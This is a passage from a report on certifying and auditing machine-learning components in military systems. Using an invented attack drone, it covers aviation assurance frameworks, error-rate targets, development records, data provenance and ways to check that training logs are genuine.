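The second pass is necessary because developers often train a network on large machines and then shrink it to run on a small one, for example by deleting connections or rounding the weights. The shrunken network may make different mistakes. Developers may also have to go back to the data or the settings after a poor result at any stage. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, since the developers have learned something from it, and they may need a new one.

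Data requirements serve many of the purposes that low-level requirements serve in DO-178C. They cover the data's origin, accuracy, relevance and labelling, how well the data represent the operating domain, and how independent the test set is of the training set. Traceability here requires the developer to be able to follow each data set back to its source and show that every operation along the way is reproducible.

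The developer must also define the operating domain by parameters and ranges, including details such as brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. One range can depend on another, so the drone's range might extend to 1,000 metres in clear air but only 400 in haze. This is hard to do, and Werner (2026) complains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* that developers get no further guidance on it.

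EASA's most ambitious objective concerns generalisation, meaning performance on inputs that the model has not seen. Write E_in for the error rate on the training data and E_out for the error rate in operation. The difference between them is the generalisation gap, G. EASA asks for a guarantee of the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

which means that the gap is smaller than some tolerance ε, with only a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. One classic result gives

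G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible a family of models is. Roughly, d is the largest number of examples that the family could fit whatever labels they carried. More data shrink the gap, and more flexible models widen it.

For large networks, the formula requires too much data. If d is one million, which is modest for an image network, keeping the gap below 5 percentage points would require about 3.5 billion labelled pictures. EASA says that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now it suggests bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity, which developers can calculate from a large separate test set. Both kinds of bound assume that the pictures in operation come from the same distribution as the data, so the army couldn't use either to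 predict how its summer-trained drone would perform in snow.

EASA says it will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, because it has little operational experience and lacks ways to show compliance with some of the harder objectives. It began turning its guidance into rules with a proposal in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal was open for comment for three months. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026.

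### York's safety-case method

The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, organises similar work around a safety case. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

| Stage | What the developer has to argue | An example from the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component, and in what setting | After the link fails, the drone must not switch to a civilian vehicle |
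| Safety requirements | What performance and robustness the model needs to meet them | A maximum rate of switching when a van passes the target |
| Data management | That the data suit those requirements | The pictures include vans half hidden by trees |
| Model learning | That the type of model and its training were suitable | Why the company chose this network and these settings |
| Model verification | That the model meets its requirements on data its developers did not use | A separate team tests it on unseen video |
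| Deployment | That it still does so inside the whole system | The team repeats the tests with the drone's own camera and computer |

In practice, developers move back and forth between the stages. Much of the work would look the same under EASA's guidance, but a developer using AMLAS also has to explain why the evidence is good enough. That suits British programmes, which need a safety case anyway. Developers using AMLAS can still assume their conclusion, as happened in the Nimrod's safety case.

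### The draft aviation standard

The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing the standard that its statement of concerns called for. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it draws on AMLAS among other sources and follows a W-shaped process like EASA's. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models plus the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Conventional system standards apply down to the edge of this unit, and DO-178C applies again when programmers turn the model into software. The new standard covers the data, training and checking in between.

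The first issue of ED-324 covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only up to level C, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. If the drone's safety engineers decided that striking the wrong vehicle was a catastrophic failure and that only the recogniser prevented it, they would have no route to approval under ED-324. They would have to give the protective role to something else, such as a conventional run-time monitor.

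The standard, ED-324, is late. An earlier EUROCAE page gave a target of 31 December 2025. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE were then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's current page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Until the final version is published, a contract can't require compliance with it.

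The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of the finished product. It wants applicants to state and measure properties of the trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the operating domain. This demand is reasonable for the networks that aviation authorities are now willing to consider, because they have less critical jobs than level A software and testers may be able to measure their failure rates. An army would benefit from evidence about both the process and the product. It can repeat the measurements itself if it has its own test pictures, but the results go out of date when the enemy changes its camouflage, and the army will then need to know how the contractor built the model to have it retrained.

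### From failures per attack to misses per picture

Measuring a model's error rate is useful only if someone has worked out what the rate should be. A safety requirement applies to a whole system, for example "no more than one wrong vehicle in 1,000 attacks", while a developer usually counts errors per picture. Makers of conventional software don't have to convert the system's limit into an error rate for one component, but people expect a neural network to make some errors, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

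*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) converts an aircraft system's allowed failure rate into a limit for its neural network. The system uses a camera and the network to warn taxiing pilots about No Entry signs. The pilots also watch for the signs, so a failed warning counts as minor, and guidance allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. Safety engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system. The network is allowed 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights, which Pai converts to 2 in 10,000 signs because an average flight meets two signs.

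The system has time to examine 12 pictures of a sign before the aircraft must brake. It issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses 7 or more. If the network misses each picture with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. Setting this equal to 2 in 10,000 gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai rounds the requirement down to 0.1 to leave a margin. On these assumptions, a network that misses one picture in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

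The weak point is the assumption that the system's errors in successive pictures are independent. Glare that hides a sign in one picture will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case where all 12 pictures succeed or fail together, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive pictures are related, and uses the assumption only to set the requirements. Testers then have to check those requirements, including the target of missing no more than 2 signs in 10,000, on realistic sequences of pictures. This check is essential because meeting the target for single pictures proves little about how often the system misses a sign over a whole sequence. Even if the system missed no signs, testers would need about 15,000 separate encounters to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the target for whole sequences.

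If the drone's misses were independent, a 5 per cent miss rate would put the chance of the 30 consecutive misses that end an attack at about 1 in 10³⁹, but a single clump of trees can cause all 30. Related pictures also provide less information about the miss rate than the same number of independent ones. Pai calculates that measuring the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, takes 26,393 independent pictures. The 600 pictures from one attack run would count as far fewer than 600 towards that total.

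An average accuracy score is even less informative, because it mixes harmless errors with dangerous ones. In a test set of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them civilian, a network that calls every civilian vehicle a military truck and gets everything else right would score 99 per cent. This network would fail the drone's separate limit on mistaking civilian vehicles, but that limit also applies only to single pictures.

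Safety engineers have to start from the attack to set a usable error limit for the recogniser. If the army accepts one strike on a wrong vehicle per 1,000 attacks, and a civilian vehicle passes close to the target in one attack in 20, the recogniser must not switch to the civilian vehicle in more than one in 50 of these encounters. Testers must measure this rate on video of complete encounters. The one-in-20 figure has the same role as Boeing's one-in-1,000 assumption about the 737 MAX, and an auditor should ask where it came from.

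Even a well-derived target depends on what the drone meets. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so its failure rate depends on how often the difficult pictures turn up. Pai expresses this as

P(failure) = Σ 1[f(x) ≠ y] · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1[f(x) ≠ y] equals 1 when the network's answer f(x) differs from the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise, while Pr(x) is the probability of meeting that input. The developer controls f, but in war the enemy has a lot of influence over Pr(x). If the opposing army hangs nets over its tanks, the failure rate can rise without any change to the network.

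### Models that the methods leave out

EASA's 2024 guidance concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after delivery, and the first issue of ED-324 covers only these. The drone's recogniser fits this description, and so does each version of Zvook, the Ukrainian sound recogniser, although its makers would have to repeat much of the work for every new version.

EASA says it won't yet accept models that keep learning in use. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, its limit is level D. The finished guidance also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers might use to teach a drone to steer. Christensen (2025) notes in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* that the W-shaped process does not yet address it. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new issue of its concept paper that adds reinforcement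 learning and systems that may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). It took comments until 12 August. EUROCAE plans to publish, by 30 June 2027, its own study of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

Generative models, such as those that write text, fit these methods worst. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train these models for a general objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what they can do. A staff officer might ask such a model to summarise reports, compare routes or suggest targets, but no data requirement written before training would have described those tasks. The supplier may also update the model without telling the army, in which case the army is using a version that nobody has assessed.

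## What a development record must contain

The Department of Defense describes traceability for a learned component as the ability to reconstruct how an algorithm came to behave as it does. This is a useful test for a development record. If a drone follows the wrong vehicle, an investigator can't learn why from its file of weights and must rely on what the developers wrote down or saved during development. The record should contain any item that would answer a question the investigator is likely to ask.

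The UK Ministry of Defence sets out most of its demands on data and models in paragraphs 156 to 165 of JSP 936. The directive separates what a team "must" do from what it "should" do, and an auditor has to check which applies. For example, it requires a team to record where its data came from, but only recommends documenting why the team chose its training settings.

### Purpose and hazards

The record begins with the intended use and the operating domain. An investigator can use these to tell whether the unit used the component for the job and in the conditions its developers intended. If the domain excludes snow and the drone failed in snow, the investigator should first question whoever sent it there. The entry needs a date and a version number because people tend to widen a system's use later, as Boeing did when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

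A hazard log lists what could go wrong, what might cause it, what somebody did about it and whether the matter is closed. If the system fails, the log shows whether anyone foresaw the failure. Each closed entry should point to the test or design change that closed it, so that an auditor can check whether the hazard was dealt with.

### The data

JSP 936 requires developers to record the provenance of data from collection until it enters the model. For each data set, that means recording who collected it, where, when and with which sensor, and what anyone has done to it since. An investigator can use the dates to check whether the images are older than the enemy's current camouflage. The sensor matters because a model trained on sharp images may fail with a cheaper camera. The Department of Defense would also like the record to include the original purpose of the collection and a contact at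 the source whom an investigator can question.

Labelling rules tell the people who mark the pictures what to do in doubtful cases, such as a vehicle half hidden by trees. An investigator needs the rules to find out whether the model made a mistake of its own or learned one from people. A company can measure how reliable the labels are by giving the same pictures to two labellers and counting how often they disagree. The record should give this rate for each kind of picture, because an overall rate can hide serious problems. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 pictures show vehicles under nets, and the labellers disagree on half of those but on only 1 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is just under 2 per cent, which looks fine, even though the labels for netted vehicles are close to worthless.

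Developers may clean a data set by deleting errors and outliers, but a blurred picture that looks useless in an office may be typical of what a drone sees in combat. A list of exclusions, with reasons, shows which conditions were removed from the training data. Developers may also deliberately change the proportions of objects in the data. JSP 936 accepts that rare objects might need more than their natural share for the model to learn to recognise them. Too many examples can cause what testers call "giraffing", named after models that detect giraffes in pictures without any because the training data contained too many.

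Synthetic data are pictures that a computer has made or altered. They are cheap and let a developer add scenes that are hard to photograph. However, a model can pick up on features in them that people don't notice. If a drawing program gives every camouflage net the same neat edge, the network may learn to rely on that edge. The Department of Defense suggests running principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on the real and synthetic pictures separately. If the results differ greatly, the synthetic pictures may be flawed. An investigator can repeat this check only if the record marks every synthetic picture and identifies the program that made it.

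All these data change over time as people correct labels and add pictures. JSP 936 requires developers to keep any data that influence the model's output under configuration management as strict as that for the model itself. In practice, every change creates a new numbered version and the old one stays available. Without the old versions, nobody can tell which labels a particular model was trained on. The record must also list which pictures were used for training and which for testing. Neighbouring pictures from one video are almost identical, so a team that splits them at random puts near-copies in both sets and gets an inflated test score.

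### Training, failed runs and conversion

To repeat a training run, an investigator needs the exact code and software libraries, the settings, the random seed, and the base model if the developer started from one. The seed is a number that fixes all the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. With everything else equal, the same seed should give almost the same model, although some processors add numbers in a varying order, which produces small differences.

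The record should give the penalty function its own entry among the settings. The Department of Defense wants testers to know it because the training program has no other guidance on what a good answer is. If the penalty for missing a tank is ten times the penalty for misreading a van, the network will tend to misread more vans. The entry shows an investigator that somebody chose this trade-off, perhaps without asking the army.

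The same guidebook advises programmes to retain test data from the whole development history. This has to include the versions that failed, for two reasons. An investigator can run old versions on a new problem and find out when it first appeared. Failed versions also show how much luck went into the successful one. Suppose a version really recognises 94 per cent of armoured vehicles and takes a test on 1,000 of them, with a pass mark of 95 per cent. It has about a one-in-ten chance of passing. If the company trains 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

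1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

When versions of the same network take the same test, chance tends to affect their results in similar ways, so the true figure would be lower. But an auditor who sees only the version that passed can't adjust for this.

The record must also cover the version of the model that runs on the drone. Developers usually shrink a network to fit a small computer, and JSP 936 requires them to analyse the differences whenever they tested the model on something other than the final system. A list of the pictures on which the two versions disagree is more useful for this than their average scores, which can match even when the versions fail on different pictures. The record should also hold a fingerprint of the final file, a short number computed from its contents, so that an investigator can check whether the drone carried the model that the team tested. How an auditor can trust the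 fingerprint itself is a separate question.

### Weaknesses, waivers and approvals

JSP 936 requires every model for real-world use to come with the information that people need to judge the risk of using it. The directive recommends, but doesn't require, that this include assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. If the developers knew about a fault and the pilot did not, the investigator should look at why the warning didn't reach the pilot. However, a list of weaknesses would also help an enemy hide. The directive requires a model built from classified data to carry at least the same classification, and a higher one may be necessary when many pieces of data are combined. A pilot may therefore need a shorter version of the list, and the record should show what that version left out.

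A waiver is permission to skip something the plan requires. JSP 936 lists a process for agreeing waivers among the normal objectives of planning, so a waiver isn't a sign of misconduct. It becomes a problem when nobody can find it, as with the missing agreement in the 737 MAX review. A good entry records what the team skipped, why, who agreed and when the permission expires.

The record also needs to show which version of the model an official approved and which reports the official had at the time. Without both, a signature is of little use because an investigator cannot tell whether the official ignored a warning or never received it.

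### What the standard documents leave out

Developers already write several kinds of document that cover parts of a development record. A datasheet, which the American guidebook calls a data card, describes one data set. A model card describes one trained model. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's models, data sets and software. It extends the parts lists that companies already keep for ordinary software.

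| Document | What it records well | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | Source, purpose, dates, labels, changes and known limits of one data set | The models trained on it and how they performed |
| Model card | Purpose, test scores and limits of one model | The full history of the data, failed versions, safeguards elsewhere in the system |
| AI bill of materials | Exact names and versions of parts, licences, links between models and data | Reasons for decisions, test evidence, approvals |

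The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office publishes templates for data and model cards in *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance*. The appendix includes a table showing who fills in each field of the data card. This is sensible, since the engineer who trains a model may not know how the pictures were labelled.

Model cards are popular because they are short and easy to compare. Their main weakness is that a supplier can fill one with claims and attach no evidence. For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) drew on 28 interviews and a workshop with industry. One official told them that people can "just write down an opinion on the model card". They also found that suppliers tend to promote their product instead of setting out its limits. *TAIBOM* (2025) adds that model cards do not fully record where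 training data came from or whether anyone tampered with it.

For a military system, Powell and Oswald prefer a longer system card, which covers the model and everything around it. Their template has separate entries for where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from, and for how they were combined. According to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, the UK Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners includes short model-card templates but warns that model cards alone don't show enough of the risks, so teams also need data cards and system cards.

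Bills of materials are better at exact identification. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists the fields of one widely used format, SPDX 3.0. They cover data collection and processing, noise in the data, training settings and known biases. Fields for configuration and deployment were only proposed for the next version, which is a serious gap for a drone whose neural network has been shrunk to fit a different computer. However, the field list in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes the deployment platform, sampling methods and the size of the test sets.

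An army could ask for all three documents and still get no record of failed runs, no waivers and no hazard log. The documents work best as summaries of the full record and indexes to it. A bill of materials is particularly useful for finding every other model that used a suspect data set.

### A specimen record

This record for the invented drone is much shorter than a real one would be. The company wanted more pictures of armoured vehicles, so it bought some from a desert training range and added them to its own farmland pictures from the same summer.

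| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Use and operating domain | Finds and follows vehicles for a small attack drone, in daylight over open farmland without snow or fog, with camera type 1, up to 1,000 metres |
| Hazard 4 | Component switches to a civilian vehicle after the link fails. Measures: limit on misread civilian vehicles; drone breaks off if it loses its vehicle. Open, awaiting tests on full video |
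| Data set A | 300,000 pictures from a farmland range, June to August, camera type 1. Two people labelled every tenth picture and disagreed on 2 per cent |
| Data set B | 40,000 pictures from a desert range, July, camera type 2, bought with labels. One labeller per picture, labelling rules version 1 |
| Exclusions | 6,000 blurred pictures removed from A |
| Synthetic data | 20,000 pictures from A, darkened by computer |
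| Training | Code version 31, settings file 12, seed 7. Base model bought from a commercial laboratory; its training data are secret |
| Version 8 | Trained on A and the synthetic pictures. Recognised 94.1 of 100 armoured vehicles. Failed |
| Version 9 | As version 8, with B added. Recognised 95.9 of 100; mistook 0.8 of 100 civilian vehicles. Passed |
| Version 9D | Version 9 with rounded weights, for the drone's computer. Scores 95.4 and 0.9. Passed |
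| Known weaknesses | Misses more vehicles beyond 800 metres. Test pictures show tanks under nets, but no other vehicles under nets |
| Waiver 2 | B accepted without a second labeller, to meet the delivery date. Agreed by the programme manager, 2 September |
| Approval | Version 9D, for the operating domain above. Programme manager, 9 September, on test report 9D and hazard log issue 5 |

A careful reader could already object to data set B. It comes from a desert and a different camera, and nobody checked the labellers' work. JSP 936 recommends that developers validate that their data is relevant to the operating domain, and the record contains no sign that anybody did.

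### Tracing a fault through the record

In October, pilots report that the drone marks trucks under camouflage nets as tanks. A farmer who parks a truck under netting could be in danger, so the army wants to find the cause quickly.

The investigator learns from the operational log that the drones carried version 9D. Her team photographs 50 trucks under nets and runs the pictures through the model, which calls 42 of them tanks. Rounding the weights might have caused this, so she tries version 9, which makes the mistake 41 times. Version 8 makes it only 5 times. The fault must have arrived with version 9, and according to the record, the only difference between versions 8 and 9 is data set B.

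She then searches B for nets. It has 3,000 pictures of vehicles under nets, all labelled "tank". The company that sold the pictures kept a list of the vehicles on the range, and from it she can tell that 1,500 of the pictures show trucks. Under version 1 of the labelling rules, labellers had to mark any vehicle under a net as a tank, probably because the first exercise at the range involved only tanks.

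So far she has only a strong suspicion. To test it, the company corrects the 1,500 labels and retrains the model with the same code, settings and seed. The new version calls 6 of the 50 trucks tanks. Repeating the comparison between the old and corrected labels with a few other seeds makes it unlikely that the improvement was luck. The experiment establishes the cause, but the company could not have run it without the record. The bill of materials then shows her which other models learned from B.

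She still has to explain why the tests missed the fault. The army's two requirements cover armoured vehicles that the model fails to recognise and civilian vehicles that it mistakes for military ones, so calling an army truck a tank breaks neither. The mislabelled pictures may even have helped version 9 pass, because the only vehicles under nets in the test were tanks, and a model that calls everything under a net a tank would get all of them right. Calling a farmer's lorry a tank would have counted as an error, but the test included no lorries under nets. The programme manager could have read about this under "known weaknesses" a week after waiving the second labeller.

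If the company had deleted version 8 because it failed, engineers could have trained it again from the code, settings and data still on file, but the search would have been slower. If those records had also been missing, the investigator would have had to treat the farmland pictures, the desert pictures, the darkened copies, the settings and the base model all as possible causes.

### When the base model's data are secret

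A base model is a network already trained on a very large general data set. The buyer trains it further on a smaller data set of its own, as the drone company did, which saves a lot of labelling. The company's investigator was lucky that versions 8 and 9 started from the same base model, because she could rule it out as the cause without knowing anything about it. If version 8 had made the same mistake and the labels in data set A had been correct, she might have traced the mistake to the base model and been unable to investigate further.

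Secrecy leaves other questions open. The laboratory's collection may have included pictures that the army later used for testing, which would make the test scores too high, and nobody could correct them. An attacker may have planted pictures in the collection. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, warn that purchased weights can carry a hidden backdoor or the effects of poisoned data into a fielded system, so they want bills of materials to cover the data's history. The buyer also can't tell which countries, seasons or vehicles the original pictures covered.

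Large suppliers usually disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on how much they disclose about their general-purpose models. They averaged 15 per cent on the properties of their training data, the lowest result of any area, and 31 per cent on how they acquired it. On data acquisition, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored 10 per cent or less, while AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer scored above 50 per cent. The index doesn't cover every small image network that a drone maker might buy, but the higher scores show that disclosure is commercially possible.

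British rules are hard to reconcile with a secret collection. Paragraph 202 of JSP 936 requires assured and documented provenance for all data used to train and test the AI, including third-party data. Paragraph 201, which suppliers will naturally prefer, allows them to build on commercial software and data that are hard to assure, but calls for a "compelling" argument that this has not undermined confidence in the result. Together, the two paragraphs seem to rule out simply recording the origin of training data as "unknown", though a programme office under pressure may well accept it.

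A buyer can recover some of the missing information. Powell and Oswald suggest contract terms that oblige suppliers to disclose it, questionnaires about how they collected their data, and visits to their sites. If a supplier still refuses, the buyer has to fill in what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense suggests inviting bids with different levels of disclosure, which would at least show how much more suppliers charge to disclose more. A programme can compare that difference in price with the cost of extra testing.

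A laboratory can also create a verifiable record of its data without disclosing the data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes recording identifiers for each data set and each change to it, and binding them to the model's fingerprint. If investigators gained the right to see the collection after an accident, they could check that the laboratory was showing them the original. Until then, they would know that a fixed collection exists but not what it contains.

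More testing can show how the drone treats trucks under nets if somebody thinks to test them, but it can't reveal a trigger that nobody has thought of. That risk may be acceptable in software that sorts maintenance reports. For a component that nobody can overrule in the last 500 metres, a base model with open training data looks like the better choice, even if the company has to label more pictures to reach the same score.

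### Paperwork that nobody reads

Engineers have good reason to fear that keeping development records will become a formality. The Nimrod's safety case missed the fire risk, and a longer document wouldn't have saved the aircraft. A small company that retrains its model every week can't write a new record each time, and if it is required to, it will copy the previous week's.

The usual reply is that a record's contents should depend on the risk and that computers should generate most of them. Adjusting the contents to the risk is well established. DO-178C requires far less at level D than at level A, and JSP 936 repeatedly calls for effort in proportion to the risk. Automatic generation is newer, and the evidence on it is mixed.

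Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no bill reached 70. The required fields, such as the format's version and the document's serial number, were always complete, but the fields for the model card's contents averaged about 20 per cent. Only 39 per cent of the bills named any data set, and about a quarter gave training settings. Almost all had something in the description field, but only 211 contained a meaningful description.

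The generator didn't cause much of this, because it only collects what people have published. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a similar finding by D'Avino and colleagues, who attributed 99.18 per cent of the missing data fields in their own bills to information that was either absent from the model card or in a section their tool didn't map. Many people who post models on a public site have no duty to document them, whereas a defence contractor can lose a payment for failing to do so. Still, a programme office that only checks whether the required fields are full would have passed all 97,940.

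Automation works much better when the tool records training as it happens instead of working from a summary afterwards. A program can save the code version, settings, seed, data fingerprints and test scores of every run without anyone having to remember. It can't determine why somebody accepted data set B without a second labeller, or that an army truck under a net matters to a pilot. One official told Powell and Oswald that software that fills in model cards "takes the responsibility away from people to consider whether there is more" to communicate.

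The objection is therefore strong against long written documents but weak against automatic logs, which nobody needs to read until something goes wrong. The drone's investigator used about half a dozen entries, and it didn't matter that the rest had sat unread since September. Failed versions also take up little storage. A network with 250 million weights takes up about one gigabyte at four bytes per weight, so a hundred of them would fit on a small portable disk.

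A development record should require the same logging at every level of risk, but less human effort for low-risk components. A programme can save a lot of money on a low-risk component by asking for fewer second labellers, written justifications and independent reviews. Logging fewer training runs saves very little, and the programme may never be able to recover the missing records if the component is later given a more dangerous job.

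The written part can then be short, but somebody has to read it before approval. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has a system called Bailo in which every model card goes through a technical review and a policy review. Reviewers can still approve a card without checking it properly. A programme office could check for this by inventing a fault, such as the one with the nets, and asking an engineer from outside the project to trace it through the record.

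## How an auditor can tell that a record is genuine and complete

The investigator who traced the drone's fault to data set B relied on the company's own files. She assumed that version 8 had scored 94.1, that the company had disclosed every version it trained, and that nobody had edited the log in October. An auditor can't make these assumptions, because a company that expects trouble has a reason to change its record.

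An auditor needs a record to be unaltered, attributable, complete and true. It is unaltered if nobody has changed it since it was written, and attributable if the auditor can tie each entry to the person or machine that made it. It is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant, and true if its entries match what happened. Cryptography is almost perfect for showing that a record is unaltered and fairly good for showing who made each entry. It helps only a little with completeness and hardly at all with truth, so to check those an auditor has to repeat some of the work or find evidence that the company doesn't control.

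### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash is a fingerprint that identifies a file in the record, and a hash function is the formula that computes it. Changing one pixel of one picture gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An auditor who noted a data set's hash in September can therefore tell in October whether the data has changed.

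A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer's software makes the signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key, so it does little to identify the signer if the whole team shares the programme manager's key. For a trusted timestamp, an outside service adds the date to a record's hash and signs both. The record must then have existed by that date, although the events in it could still be invented.

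A hash chain protects a whole log because each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the model's score in tenths of a point, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if somebody raises the first score to 95.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 scored 94.1 | 0 × 7 + 941 = 941 | 941 | 951 |
| Version 9 scored 95.9 | 941 × 7 + 959 = 7,546 | 546 | 616 |
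| Version 9D scored 95.4 | 546 × 7 + 954 = 4,776 | 776 | 266 |

Raising version 8's score turns a fail into a pass, but it also breaks every later hash. An auditor who had kept only the final number, 776, would notice. (A cheat could easily adjust another score to get back to 776 here, which is why real systems use much stronger functions.)

The company could also change the first entry and recalculate the whole chain. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that people can edit or regenerate ordinary logs after training without leaving any evidence, and a chain kept only inside the company has the same weakness. Somebody outside the company has to hold the latest hash. If the company sent the hash to the army every evening, it could rewrite only the current day's entries without being caught.

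For large data sets, developers use a Merkle tree. They hash each picture with its label, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single "root" hash covers the whole set. The company can then prove that a picture and its label belong to a set of 340,000 by handing over both, along with about 19 hashes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a research review, describes a shift from editable logs towards records of this kind.

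### Missing runs and false labels

If the company trained twelve versions and logged only three, the hash chain would still be valid and show no gap, because it links only the entries that somebody made. The hashes for the 1,500 trucks labelled "tank" in data set B would also have been valid, because the labels were already wrong when the company bought the data.

Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, found that a few dozen false labels could ruin a sound classifier's recognition of one type of vehicle without changing its overall accuracy. An auditor could use hashes to detect labels that somebody switched after the company had hashed them, but not false labels that a dishonest labeller had entered before then.

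An army can make it harder for a company to hide training runs by requiring it to register each run before starting it. An auditor can then see when a registered run has no result. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for scientists, who post the full plan of a training run to a shared log before starting it. The log keeps every posted attempt, including rejected ones. But scientists may first experiment off the log as much as they like, and a company with the same freedom could train 20 versions in private and register only a repeat of the luckiest.

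An auditor can look for unlogged training runs in other organizations' records. Suppose a cloud provider billed the company for 900 hours of computing and the logged runs account for 600. The company should be able to explain the other 300, perhaps as crashed runs or work for another customer. A company that owns its computers receives no such bill, so the contract might require it to train on machines that the ministry can meter.

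An auditor can check labels by having someone relabel a sample, but a random sample can miss a problem. The bad labels in data set B make up about 0.4 per cent of all 340,000 labels. A random sample of 500 would miss all of them about one time in nine, and would otherwise usually include two or three, which would look like ordinary mistakes. If the auditor instead took 20 pictures of vehicles under nets and compared their labels with the range's list of vehicles, about ten of the labels would be wrong.

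### Repeating the training

The most direct check on a training record is to train the model again from it. Even with the same code, data, settings and seed, the weights often differ, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can vary between runs. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

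Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units and combine the parts in an order that depends on the hardware (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). Different makes of processor also produce different random numbers from the same seed, so they may shuffle the pictures differently. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

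These differences start tiny and grow as training continues. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues trained a small image network for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, settings and order of pictures. The final weights of the two runs were 0.955 times as far apart as those of two independently trained models. When they repeated single steps from saved weights, the figure was only 0.001. A "deterministic" software setting, meant to remove the variation, reduced the full-run figure only to 0.569, and it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

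So an auditor who wants to check the computation should repeat short stretches of it. The company saves the weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints. The auditor loads one, repeats the next few hundred steps with the recorded pictures, and compares her weights W′ with the company's next checkpoint W. They match if

‖W′ − W‖ < δ

where ‖W′ − W‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights and δ is the tolerance. She can set δ by repeating an honest stretch several times on different machines. It has to be larger than the differences she finds there and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. There is no universal value, since the noise depends on the hardware, the network and the length of the stretch.

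Retraining the whole model is still useful for comparing behaviour, because networks with very different weights can make similar decisions. Suppose an auditor retrained version 9 several times from the record, and the copies mistook only about 5 of the 50 trucks under nets for tanks, while the original mistook 41. She would have good reason to suspect that the company had used other data. If the copies also mistook about 41, that would be weaker evidence in the company's favour, since many different data sets could produce that result.

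Training can be repeated exactly, but it takes longer. Donaghy and colleagues, who work for the company Gensyn, trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights with their own software, which does every sum in a fixed order. An auditor can repeat any step on a different make of processor and should get identical numbers, so she doesn't have to allow for small differences. Training ran about five times slower than with ordinary software. That might be acceptable for a drone's recogniser that normally trains in a day, but less so for a team that has to respond to new camouflage every week.

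### Proof of learning and proof of training data

Jia and colleagues designed a procedure called proof of learning, mainly for disputes over who trained a model. The trainer records the checkpoints, the settings, the order of the data and the data's hashes, then encrypts, signs and timestamps the package. To save effort, the verifier repeats only the training steps that changed the weights most, on the theory that a forger will need to include some suspiciously large changes.

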